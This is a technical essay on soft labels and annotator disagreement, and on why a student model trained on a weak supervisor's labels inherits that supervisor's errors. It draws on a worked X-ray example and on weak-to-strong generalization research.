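*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) describes a reference inferred from several readers as a construct, "not independently verified biological truth". It also notes that current reporting guidance prefers the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" when labels are uncertain.

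Other medical work is less careful. *The problem with the ‘truth’*, an article about AI and endometriosis, explains that findings can conflict because observers vary, ultrasound and MRI differ, or the disease is complicated. It then proposes that if three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently, the label could be the distribution of their opinions. That label would at least preserve the disagreement, but anyone training a model on it could not tell which cause produced the disagreement.

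Sometimes researchers have no annotator votes and must simulate them. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses about 25,000 images of eight skin conditions. No public study records several doctors' opinions on each of these images, so the researchers simulated nine dermatologists per image, who agreed with the consensus diagnosis 75% of the time on average. The simulated chance of each wrong answer depends only on the diagnosis. A textbook melanoma and a borderline one therefore get the same expected spread of votes, and the resulting soft labels contain no information about which image is more ambiguous. The paper describes this as a deliberate simplification.

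Discarding the spread can also hide real differences of opinion. Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 72% of the time. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, calibrated such sets on voted labels and found that they covered the experts' own annotations about 10% less often than intended. This result does not show whether the opinions hidden by the vote were correct.

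### How many votes it takes

Suppose the sampling model is right after all and each annotator really is a toss of a coin with a 0.6 chance of yes. A vote share from n people then has a typical error (its standard deviation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

The spread of the votes also underestimates the true spread, which is 0.24 here. With n annotators, it averages 1 − 1/n times the true value, so with a single annotator it is always zero.

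| Annotators | Typical error of the vote share | Average spread of the votes | Chance that a majority votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.235 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.238 | 2% |

Six annotators are too few to say much about a single image. If each has a 60% chance of saying yes, there is an 18% chance of a majority for no, a 28% chance of a tie and a 5% chance that all six agree. Fifty annotators are enough to distinguish a 60% chance from 90%, but not from 65%. These sizes are close to those of the main datasets, which have about six people per image in the studies by Collins and colleagues and Pavlovic and colleagues, about 50 per image in CIFAR-10H, and 100 per sentence pair in ChaosNLI, where people judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

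When annotator votes are scarce, Klees and colleagues pass each vote on to similar images. They prove that if similar images have similar label probabilities and the dataset is large enough, the estimated probabilities come close to the true ones even with far fewer than one vote per image.

That proof and the table both assume the coin model. If annotators guess or misunderstand the question, a larger crowd gives a more precise estimate of what *the crowd* tends to say. A million people who can't read X-rays would give a vote share very close to 0.6 for a scan whose right answer is 1.

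### What students learn from each kind of label

The usual argument for vote shares is that students trained on them do better. This is evidence that the shares contain something useful, but that evidence depends on what "better" is measured against.

In a study published in November 2025, Singh and colleagues compared soft and hard labels on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, 3,700 texts from POPQUORN, and 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, chosen to cover the full range of disagreement. To isolate the effect of the labels, they kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, repeating each run ten times. The average cut of 32% in KL divergence that they report looks too high, because their values for each dataset give cuts of 32% for CIFAR-10H, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for POPQUORN, an average of about 20%.

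They also checked whether the student was uncertain about the same items as the annotators. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the two entropies rose from 0.13 with hard labels to 0.28 with soft ones, which is a clear improvement but still a weak correlation. Both measures use the votes as the standard, so a student that copied the annotators' guesses would score well on them too. Accuracy has the same problem, since the majority vote decides which answer is correct.

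Even when soft labels improve a model's fit to held-out votes, the gain may have little to do with the votes on each image. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, one group of student models trained on uniform labels for the 900 images under study. A uniform label gives every category the same probability, so it contains no information about the image. (The students also saw several thousand other images with hard labels.) Their cross-entropy against held-out votes was 1.60, compared with 2.03 for hard labels and 1.33 for the CIFAR-10H votes. Labels that only discouraged confidence were therefore enough for about 60% of the improvement. The rest suggests that vote shares contain some information about particular images.

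Pavlovic and colleagues compared two supervisors with different uncertainties. They used a sample from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and images from Ambiguous-MNIST, whose creators blended pairs of digits with an image generator and took the soft labels from an existing digit classifier. About six people judged each image. Their most popular answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images, and from the classifier's top answer for about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images.

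They then trained three small networks on each kind of label. The results below are for LeNet, the most capable, on the synthetic images that people disagreed about.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy against the classifier's top answers | Accuracy against people's top answers | KL divergence from people's soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's soft labels | 88.0% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| People's majority votes | 56.8% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
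| People's soft labels | 59.4% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Each student scored best on labels from the kind of supervisor that had trained it. The student trained on the classifier's labels learned them well, including the parts that people don't recognise. On images where all the human annotators agreed, this student matched their answer only 77.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the student trained on human soft labels. In another network, confidence after training on the classifier's labels correlated at only −0.10 with the share of people who were unsure, compared with −0.72 after training on human soft labels.

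The researchers reasonably conclude that this classifier's labels are no substitute for human judgment. It is harder to say which set of labels is closer to p*, because nobody wrote the blended digits and so there is no intended digit. If the question is what people see, human votes are almost by definition the better answer, and the comparison shows how poorly one model's uncertainty can approximate human uncertainty.

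The writer of each MNIST digit meant a particular number. A person told to write a 7 may produce something that most people read as a 1, and 1 may well be the best guess from the pixels alone. The 3% of changed labels could therefore be correct readings of ambiguous images or mistakes that a better reader would avoid.

One way to avoid the problem is to create data for which p* is known. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) does this with normalizing flows, which are image generators that can also calculate how likely they were to produce a given image. The paper uses separate generators for cats, dogs and wild animals. If the cat generator is three times as likely as the dog generator to produce a certain image, and the wild-animal generator almost never would, then the true probability of cat is 0.75. No annotator is involved, so none of the uncertainty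 in the label comes from ignorance.

Khorasani and colleagues compared students trained on these probabilities (soft labels) with students trained on only the most likely category (hard labels). Both kinds of label have the correct top answer, so any difference must come from the probabilities. Soft labels gave higher accuracy, by up to about one percentage point, at four of five dataset sizes between 100 and 5,000 images. Hard labels were slightly better at 500 images. The students trained on soft labels were also well calibrated, with an average gap of about 0.018 between confidence and accuracy. A label that reflects only ambiguity therefore teaches a student how confident to be without misleading it about the answer, and departing from the label would not improve the student.

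The small gain in accuracy isn't surprising, because the animal images contain very little ambiguity. The average entropy of p* is 0.012, compared with 0.673 for a label of 0.6. Some of the doubt in these labels also comes from the researchers' choice to smooth the probabilities with a temperature of 500, which makes them slightly less exact than the description suggests. If two generators' log-likelihoods differ by 1,000, the exact probability of the less likely animal is practically zero, but smoothing raises it to 0.12.

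## Why the student inherits the supervisor's ignorance

In the experiment with animal images, every label was the true probability or close to it, so copying the labels was the best a student could do. In the X-ray example, this holds only for group A. The 500 labels in group B are wrong, but ordinary training teaches the student to copy them just as closely, even if the student could have read those scans perfectly.

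The argument has three premises:

1. For each input, the prediction with the lowest average cross-entropy is the average of that input's labels.
2. A single supervisor who always gives the same input the same label has only one label to average, which is q(x).
3. The student can produce q(x) for every input, and has enough data and training to get there.

The student therefore outputs q(x), whatever p*(x) is. The student's ability affects only the last premise, which is more likely to hold for a more capable student.

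### The average label has the lowest loss

Suppose the same input appears many times in the training data with different labels. Write P for the label on any one occasion, p̄ for the average label and s for the student's prediction. Cross-entropy multiplies each probability in the label by a logarithm that depends only on s, so the average loss over all the labels equals the loss on the average label. That loss splits into entropy and KL divergence as before:

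$$\mathbb{E}[H(P,s)\mid x] = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln s_c = H(\bar p) + D_{KL}(\bar p \parallel s)$$

Training can change only the KL divergence, which is never below zero:

$$-D_{KL}(\bar p \parallel s) = \sum_c \bar p_c \ln\frac{s_c}{\bar p_c} \le \sum_c \bar p_c\left(\frac{s_c}{\bar p_c}-1\right) = \sum_c s_c - \sum_c \bar p_c = 0$$

The inequality holds because ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only when the student's probability for every answer matches the average label.

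*On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (Miller, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) proves this result for yes/no questions. In its medical example, a hundred patients have the same symptom, and 90 of them have the disease. A model trained on their diagnoses, ninety 1s and ten 0s, will output 0.9.

Squared error also gives 0.9, but not every loss does. Miller and colleagues mention the fourth power of the error as one that doesn't, and in their example it would give about 0.68. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* extends the result to a whole family, the Bregman losses, for which the average is always the best prediction. Squared error and KL divergence both belong to it, so the hospital would gain nothing by switching from one to the other. (Reverse cross-entropy is outside this result.)

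### One supervisor, one label

The X-ray supervisor's label depends only on Φ(x), the information the supervisor extracts from the scan. The same scan therefore gets the same label every time, and its average label is 0.6 whether the scan clearly calls for a cast or clearly doesn't.

The supervisor could have arrived at 0.6 in the same way. According to a lemma in *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring which inputs matter to a model, the best prediction under cross-entropy is the probability of yes *given the features the model receives*. If a supervisor learns from real outcomes but can't tell the scans apart, its best prediction is 0.6. A student that learned from real outcomes would do better, because it can use more of the scan. But the student learns only from the supervisor's answers, which leave out everything the supervisor missed.

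Suppose the student can already read the scans before this training begins. It predicts 0.6 in group A, and in group B it predicts 0.99 for the clear yes scans and 0.01 for the clear no scans. The table compares this student with one that predicts 0.6 for every scan.

| Average cross-entropy | Student that can read the scans | Student that writes 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the supervisor's labels | 1.444 | 0.673 |
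| Against real outcomes | 0.342 | 0.673 |

The better student scores more than twice as badly on the measure that training uses, and training will then make it worse. Each step adjusts the score behind a prediction in proportion to the difference between the prediction and the label. That difference is 0 in group A, so those scans have no effect. For a clear yes it is 0.99 − 0.6 = 0.39, which moves the prediction down, and for a clear no it is 0.01 − 0.6 = −0.59, which moves it up. All of the adjustment comes from scans that the student had right, and it stops only when the student predicts 0.6 for them.

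This argument is about the student's output. The student's activations may still distinguish the scans after training, but the probability it outputs will be the supervisor's.

In this example the student can easily fit the labels by ignoring the scan. Other supervisors are harder to imitate. Miller and colleagues call a model "sufficiently powerful" if some setting of its parameters reproduces the average label for every input. Their example has six data points at three input values. A parabola can pass through all three averages, but a straight line usually can't. They prove that a model that can't reach the averages will come as close to them as it can, measured by the same loss.

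So even a student that fails to copy its supervisor is still trained to match q(x). Its predictions may happen to be closer to the truth than the supervisor's. Students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments usually beat their supervisors, which suggests that in practice students often don't copy them exactly.

### What the copying costs

A student that outputs 0.6 for every scan always has yes as its top answer, so it is correct for 600 of the 1,000 patients. A student that output p* would also answer yes for everyone in group A and be correct for 300 of those 500, but it would be correct for all 500 in group B. Its accuracy would be 80% instead of 60%, and its cross-entropy on real outcomes would be 0.337 nats instead of 0.673 (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

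In the hospital, the copying student would put casts on 400 people who don't need them. The better student would do this to 200, all in group A, where nobody could tell from the scan who needed a cast. The copying student is also perfectly calibrated, so it would pass the same audit as its supervisor.

The result depends on what the student trains on, and there are three obvious alternatives to the full soft label. The hospital could draw a hard label for each scan at random, with a 60% chance of yes. It could keep only the supervisor's top answer, or it could wait and use what actually happened to each patient. This is where each choice leads with unlimited data and training:

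| Training target | Prediction in group A | Prediction for a clear yes | Prediction for a clear no | Accuracy | Loss on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full soft label | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.673 |
| Hard labels sampled from it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.673 |
| Supervisor's top answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | No upper limit |
| Real outcomes | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0.337 |

As the cross-entropy formula implies, sampled labels train the student toward the same prediction as the soft label, but with more noise. Once the student predicts 0.6, a soft label of 0.6 no longer changes its prediction. A sampled yes still pulls it up by 0.4 and a sampled no pulls it down by 0.6, and these pulls cancel only on average. With 1,000 sampled labels, the share of yes will typically miss 0.6 by about 0.015. The noise is a bigger problem for a very flexible student, which can memorise which scans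 happened to get a no.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) makes the same point formally. Soft labels remove the variance from the labelling, so the student has less noise to overfit. But the paper also describes the teacher as a "possibly biased" oracle, and lower variance does not reduce that bias. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) measures the gain in a simulation by estimating the centres of two overlapping groups of points from soft and from hard labels. Soft labels helped more when one group was much rarer than the other, since there were then few points to learn from. These are good reasons to prefer soft labels to sampled ones, but they don't show that the labels are right.

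Keeping only the top answer is the worst option in the table. Every label is yes, so the training loss keeps falling as the student's predictions move towards 1 on every scan, including the 500 where uncertainty was correct. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because the top answer was already yes. But the loss on real outcomes is 1.85 for a prediction of 0.99 and 2.76 for 0.999, and it keeps rising as the prediction approaches 1.

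Students trained on a teacher's top answers don't always lose the teacher's uncertainty. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained students this way on handwritten digits and several other datasets, and the students' entropy stayed close to the teacher's. My guess is that these tasks involve little uncertainty to begin with, and that small models stop well short of complete certainty.

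Only the student in the last row of the table, which is trained on outcomes, recovers p*. In group A, the scan doesn't determine the outcome, so the student sees similar scans followed by different results, about 60% of them yes, and learns to predict 0.6. In group B, it sees every clear yes followed by a yes. But people need a supervisor's labels when they don't have outcomes to train on.

### A torn supervisor looks like a fair coin

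Suppose a supervisor is sure that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, but doesn't know which, and so gives each a probability of 50%. If someone draws a separate label for each flip from those probabilities, the labels will look like flips of a fair coin, such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails. A student that fits these labels will treat the coin as fair.

The supervisor gives a 100% chance that the next ten flips will all match, while the student gives 1 in 512. After one flip lands heads, the supervisor will give heads 100% for the next flip, but the student will still give it 50%. A single flip is enough to resolve the supervisor's ignorance, but the student has learned that ignorance as chance, so no number of observed flips will change its prediction.

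The problem comes from drawing each flip separately. If the supervisor supplied whole sequences, each one would be all heads or all tails, and a student with enough of them could learn what the supervisor believed. A soft label covers only one input at a time, so it doesn't show that all the flips in a sequence match.

In the example, neither of the supervisor's two hypotheses is a fair coin, so a student could have both of them, and many others, and still lack the fair-coin hypothesis that fits the labels. A student may therefore need to be much more capable than its supervisor before it is guaranteed to copy the supervisor's labels. But for a neural network that outputs a probability for each flip, 0.5 is no harder to produce than any other number.

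Something similar happens when the supervisor is a set of models that disagree. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains students on several sampled predictions from a teacher. An ordinary student outputs one probability per answer, so it can represent only the mean of the samples and loses the disagreement among them. The paper's alternative student outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible probabilities and how likely each one is.

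### Which errors average out

People often expect a large dataset to cancel its own mistakes, and for some mistakes it does. Suppose the radiologist's labels vary with mood, so that the same scan gets 0.5 in the morning and 0.7 in the afternoon. If the variation has nothing to do with the scan, a label has three parts:

$$\text{label} = p^*(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here b(x) is the supervisor's fixed error on input x, q(x) − p*(x), and ε is the variation, which averages to zero for every x. The average label is therefore p*(x) + b(x). Collecting more labels averages out ε but doesn't change b(x).

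In the X-ray example, the error b(x) is 0 in group A, −0.4 for a clear yes and +0.6 for a clear no. These errors cancel over all 1,000 scans, since 300 × (−0.4) + 200 × 0.6 = 0, which is why the supervisor is calibrated. But they cancel only if you pool the clear yes scans with the clear no scans. A student that can tell the two kinds apart fits each separately, so it learns the full error on both.

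Random mistakes can do less harm than their rate suggests, even when they don't cancel. Suppose another radiologist reads group B perfectly but ticks the wrong box 20% of the time, at random. The average label is 0.8 for a clear yes and 0.2 for a clear no. A student that fits these averages is underconfident, but its top answer is right on all 500 scans. It does better than the radiologist, who is wrong on 100 of them, because the radiologist's slips don't depend on anything in the scan. If the radiologist instead misread every healed fracture, the student would learn to do the same.

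Cui and Pei work out the consequences for distillation. They begin with linear regression, where a teacher's response to an input is its underlying output plus random noise with variance σ². Averaging k responses to the same input cuts that variance to σ²/k, and they prove that the variation between separately trained students falls at the same rate. The student's expected squared error on real data then has the form

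$$\text{error} = B + \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{k} + \sigma_\eta^2$$

where B is the teacher's own squared distance from the truth, c depends on the data and σ_η² is the noise in the outcomes, which corresponds to task ambiguity. Asking the teacher more often reduces only the middle term. Cui and Pei also prove that, among unbiased estimates, the average of the responses is the most precise estimate of *the teacher's output*.

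For the X-rays, suppose the supervisor gives k random yes/no answers per scan, each with a 60% chance of yes, and the hospital averages them. By the same calculation, the average squared distance between these labels and p* is 0.12 + 0.24/k. That is 0.36 with one answer, 0.168 with five and 0.122 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.12, which is the part due to the supervisor's ignorance.

Cui and Pei tested averaging mainly as a way to compress models. In one experiment, they used GPT-2, an early language model, as the teacher and trained a smaller version, DistilGPT2, as the student to answer biomedical questions. Training on five sampled responses per question instead of one raised the students' average similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353. The measure of correlation between the teacher's noise and the student's also rose, from 0.071 to 0.138, but this is weak evidence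 of faithful copying because direct fine-tuning without distillation gave 0.151.

When students were trained on one response per question, their answers varied less than the teacher's. This is consistent with the claim that sampled labels have the same limit as soft ones, because a student that sees only one long answer to each question is far from that limit. In one experiment, however, Cui and Pei trained 20 students on identical responses from the same starting point, and the students varied very slightly more than their teacher.

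In compression, the student is meant to copy the supervisor. But when the student is stronger than the supervisor, the same theorem guarantees that further training on the labels moves the student closer to the supervisor's answers, which are worse than its own.

Cui and Pei's other method has the same limitation. It combines the teacher's estimate with the student's own, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. If the teacher's variance is 0.01 and the student's is 0.04, the teacher gets 80% of the weight. That makes sense when variance is the only problem. But variance measures how consistent a supervisor is, and an ignorant supervisor can be very consistent. The X-ray supervisor writes 0.6 every time, with a variance of zero, and would therefore get all of the weight.

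Using several supervisors helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. The average label for an input is then the average across supervisors, so errors peculiar to one of them shrink while shared errors remain. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained several weak teachers on separate parts of a dataset and combined their predictions. Students of the combined teachers had a lower test loss than students of a single teacher, mostly because variance fell. The larger part of the loss was bias, which doesn't depend on which teacher did the labelling. Not all of this bias came from the teachers, since larger students had less of it.

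### Closer agreement, closer errors

Real training never reaches the limit exactly, so it matters what happens when the student only *nearly* matches its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error must then be near the supervisor's. In the notation used here, with averages over all inputs,

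$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(p^* \parallel s)] - \mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(p^* \parallel q)]\,\right| \le C\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(q \parallel s)]}$$

where C is a positive constant. The right-hand side measures the disagreement between supervisor and student, which is the quantity that training reduces. As it goes to zero, the student's error goes to the supervisor's, which for the X-rays is 0.337 nats.

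Yao and colleagues call this a paradox because a student can be much better than its supervisor only if the two disagree, and the training objective is to remove disagreement. The theorem doesn't imply that disagreement helps, though, because a student that disagrees could be worse than its supervisor by as much as it could be better.

They prove a similar result for calibration. Let MCE be the average gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies, added up over the possible answers. Then

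$$|\mathrm{MCE}(s) - \mathrm{MCE}(q)| \le 2\sqrt{1 - \exp(-\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(q \parallel s)])}$$

For yes/no questions, MCE is twice the usual calibration error. If the student and supervisor disagree by 0.01 nats, their usual calibration errors can differ by up to about 0.10. If they disagree by 0.0001 nats, the errors can differ by up to 0.01. This limit is quite loose, so only very close imitation guarantees similar calibration.

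Yao and colleagues tested this on pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply was preferred as less harmful. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model on correct labels, after which it chose the preferred reply 90.95% of the time, and then used it to supervise three larger ones. As the students made more passes through the training data, they agreed more with their supervisor and became less accurate. Their calibration error fell towards that of the supervisor, which was better calibrated. The same happened with Pythia, another family of language models.

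The largest student, GPT-2-XL, eventually became less accurate than its supervisor. Exact inheritance can't explain this, because a perfect copy would have matched the supervisor's 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. With only about 4,000 labelled examples, a large model can fit them closely without matching the supervisor on new ones, so it can learn the supervisor's mistakes and add some of its own.

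## When the student does better than its labels

Most students in weak-to-strong experiments end up better than their supervisors, though a large student can end up worse. The inheritance argument is valid, so one of its premises must be false for the students that do better. It is probably the last premise, that the student can produce the supervisor's label for every input and trains until it does. A student may be unable to reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes, and its training may stop before it has learned others. The remaining difference between its predictions and the labels is the misfit.

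Misfit helps only if the student disagrees with its labels mainly where the supervisor is wrong. It isn't good in itself, since a student that answers at random also disagrees with its labels.

### Students that beat their supervisors

Burns and colleagues worked with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. Besides the language tasks, they used chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best first move, and reward modelling, where it predicts which chatbot reply a person would prefer. They call the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels the ceiling. Their main measure is how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling a student recovers when it trains on the supervisor's labels:

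$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

In the hospital, the supervisor is right for 60% of patients and the ceiling is 80%, so a student at 70% would recover half the gap.

With plain training, students beat their supervisors in nearly every case, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while students only slightly larger than their supervisors could recover over 40%. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%, which is a concern because that task is the closest to how companies train chatbots on human judgments.

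Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly when the supervisor was right, so their agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. Actual agreement was often noticeably higher, which means the students had copied some of their supervisors' mistakes.

A student can copy some of its supervisor's mistakes and still be more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes/no questions right. The student gives the same answer on 67 of those 70 and on 13 of the 30 that the supervisor got wrong, so the two agree on 80 questions. The student has corrected 17 of the supervisor's mistakes and added three of its own, which means it gets 67 + 17 = 84 questions right.

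Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes in their labels. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels, and plain training rewards only fitting them. The trend also held when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of how often the answers matched. They suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit, at least with limited data.

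There were signs that more training would change this. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping each student at its best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap there, and about 15 more on the language tasks. (Finding that moment takes correct labels, so this isn't a usable method.)

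### Mistakes that don't fit their surroundings

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) helps explain why a mistake would be hard to fit. It studies a supervisor that is just a crude rule for film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. If there is a tie, it gives no label.

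A student whose only input is word counts can copy this rule exactly by giving those two words large weights and every other word zero. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and can only guess on the unlabelled reviews. Lang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into numbers reflecting its meaning. Reviews that mean nearly the same thing get nearly the same numbers, so this student tends to classify them the same way.

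An enthusiastic review might describe a film's villain as "horrible". The rule labels this review negative, but it labels many similar reviews positive. To copy the mistake, the student would have to label the similar reviews negative too, which would raise its training loss more than disagreeing with the one bad label.

Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let α be the share of inputs that the supervisor mislabels within one true category. Let c measure how well the good labels connect to the bad ones. It is near 1 if any sizeable set of correctly labelled inputs has a comparable share of the mislabelled ones as neighbours. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and that fits the labels reasonably well,

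$$\text{true error} \le \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

If the supervisor mislabels 20% of inputs, the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, and c is 0.8, then the student's true error is at most 16%. With c = 0 the bound would be 40%, which doesn't guarantee that the student improves on the supervisor.

In the experiment, the rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. In the worst of five runs, the student's error was 4% on the negative reviews and 35% on the positive ones. So the student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, where the measured value of c was much lower. On reviews with no label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

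The student can correct mistakes this way only when they are scattered among good labels. But the X-ray supervisor gives the label 0.6 to every clear no and every scan that resembles one, so the student has no better labels nearby to learn from.

Even when a student corrects its supervisor's answers, its probabilities may still be wrong. The student trained by the radiologist who ticked the wrong box 20% of the time gave every clear no a 0.2 probability of yes. Its top answer was right, but a student trained on scans whose true probability of yes was 0.2 would give the same output.

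### Teachers that are usually wrong

A student can learn well from a supervisor that is wrong most of the time. In *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* (2023), Yuan, Shi and colleagues deliberately trained teachers whose top answer was right for less than 30% of CIFAR-10 images. Students of these teachers reached 90% accuracy, comparable to models trained on the original labels.

A made-up case shows how this can happen. For each photograph of a truck, the teacher gives 0.5 to one wrong category, 0.3 to truck, and 0.025 to each of the other eight. The favoured wrong category changes from image to image, and each of the nine comes up equally often. The teacher's top answer is therefore always wrong. But if the student can't predict which wrong category the teacher will favour for a given image, it learns the average label, which gives 0.3 to truck and about 0.08 to each of the other categories,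 so it answers "truck" every time.

Yuan and colleagues reduce each soft label to the set of its top few answers, and prove conditions under which a student can learn the right answers from such sets. One number is how often the right answer is missing from the set. The other is a limit on how often any particular wrong answer appears in it. With enough data, it is sufficient for the two to add up to less than 1. (They call the second number the "ambiguity degree", but it has nothing to do with task ambiguity, since they assume that every image has one right answer.)

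With only two possible answers, the set can hold just one, and the method loses most of its benefit. In group B of the X-rays, the supervisor's top answer is always "yes". The right answer is therefore missing from the set for 40% of the scans, and the wrong answer "yes" is in the set for every scan whose answer is "no". These two rates, 0.4 and 1, add up to 1.4, so the condition fails.

The truck student also shows that accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are right. It picks the correct answer every time, but gives that answer a probability of only 0.3 when the true probability is 1. The other 0.7 doesn't mean that the photographs are ambiguous.

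### How misfit can guarantee a gain

In 2024, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee that applies to numerical predictions, so the target can be a probability. Write s for the student's prediction and q for the supervisor's label, as before. With averages over all inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-p^*)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(q-p^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-q)^2]$$

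The last term is the misfit, so the student's error is below the supervisor's by at least that much.

This requires that the set of prediction rules the student can learn contain the truth and be convex, which means that the average of any two rules in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if the student trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network.

In this geometric proof, each prediction rule is a point, and the average squared difference between two rules is their squared distance. The labels q are a point outside the student's set, and training takes the student to s, the nearest point in the set. The truth p* is also in the set. The lines from s to q and from s to p* must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step from s towards p* would bring the student closer to q, and s wouldn't be the nearest point. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees,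 the inequality is an equality by Pythagoras' theorem. If the angle is wider, the gain is larger.

So a gain is guaranteed only if the student can express the truth but cannot express the labels. The X-ray student in the inheritance argument could express both, so the nearest rule to the labels was the labels themselves. The misfit was therefore zero, and no gain was guaranteed.

Suppose instead that pretraining prevents a student from treating a clear yes and a clear no alike, by restricting it to rules that lie at least halfway from the labels to the truth. The labels are 0.6 everywhere, and the closest the student can get to them is 0.6 in group A, 0.8 for a clear yes and 0.3 for a clear no. The supervisor's average squared distance from p* is 0.12, and the student's is 0.03. The misfit is also 0.03, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.09, and the student does better than that.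 Its accuracy is 80%, the highest possible, although its predictions in group B are still half as far from the truth as the supervisor's labels.

Charikar and colleagues also allow for students that can't represent the truth exactly or have limited data. The extra error terms from limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In their experiments on simulated data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

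*Accuracy Is Not Value* asks which mistakes a student filters out and which it inherits. For a linear student trained on squared error, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits the first part in full and drops the second. If A is the part of the truth that the student can't represent, then

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited part}, \qquad \text{gain} = \text{dropped part} - A$$

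Two equally accurate sets of supervisors can therefore produce students with different errors. In one example, both sets have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

This is discouraging for the X-ray example. The supervisor's error is 0.6 − p*. A linear student that can represent p* and can also give every scan the same number can represent the difference between them, so it inherits all of the error. Being better at reading scans doesn't help. Being bad at imitating this supervisor would help, but "always say 0.6" is about the easiest rule to imitate. Mistakes that followed an elaborate pattern would be harder to imitate, and so would do the student less harm.

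The student also can't tell from the labels which case it is in. The paper constructs two situations with the same inputs and the same supervisors' labels but different correct answers. Training on one supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 in the first situation and lowers it by 3 in the second. No amount of unlabelled data distinguishes them, so someone has to supply at least a few correct labels. All of the paper's experiments are synthetic, and it is still unknown how often accuracy misleads people about real supervisors.

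### The average of the possible teachers

Classifiers usually violate the convexity assumption, because they turn their scores into probabilities with a nonlinear formula. Xu and colleagues avoid the assumption by averaging over many possible training runs instead of looking at one supervisor and one student. Their inequality has the same form, for any Bregman loss D:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(p^*, s)] \le \mathbb{E}[D(p^*, q)] - \mathbb{E}[D(s, q)] + \varepsilon$$

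The remainder ε is zero if the student's prediction equals the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. (For squared error this is the ordinary average. For KL divergence in this direction, it is an average of logarithms, rescaled to give probabilities.)

To see what that means, imagine that a supervisor's labels depend partly on which cases it happened to learn from. For one scan it might write 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances, and the student comes out the same either way. The average of the compatible teachers is 0.6. Suppose the student predicts 0.6 too:

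| True probability | Teachers' average squared error | Student's squared error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The gain is the same in both rows because it equals the variance between the teachers. The student no longer reproduces the ways its own teacher happened to differ from the average teacher. If all the possible teachers share some ignorance, their average has it too, and so does the student.

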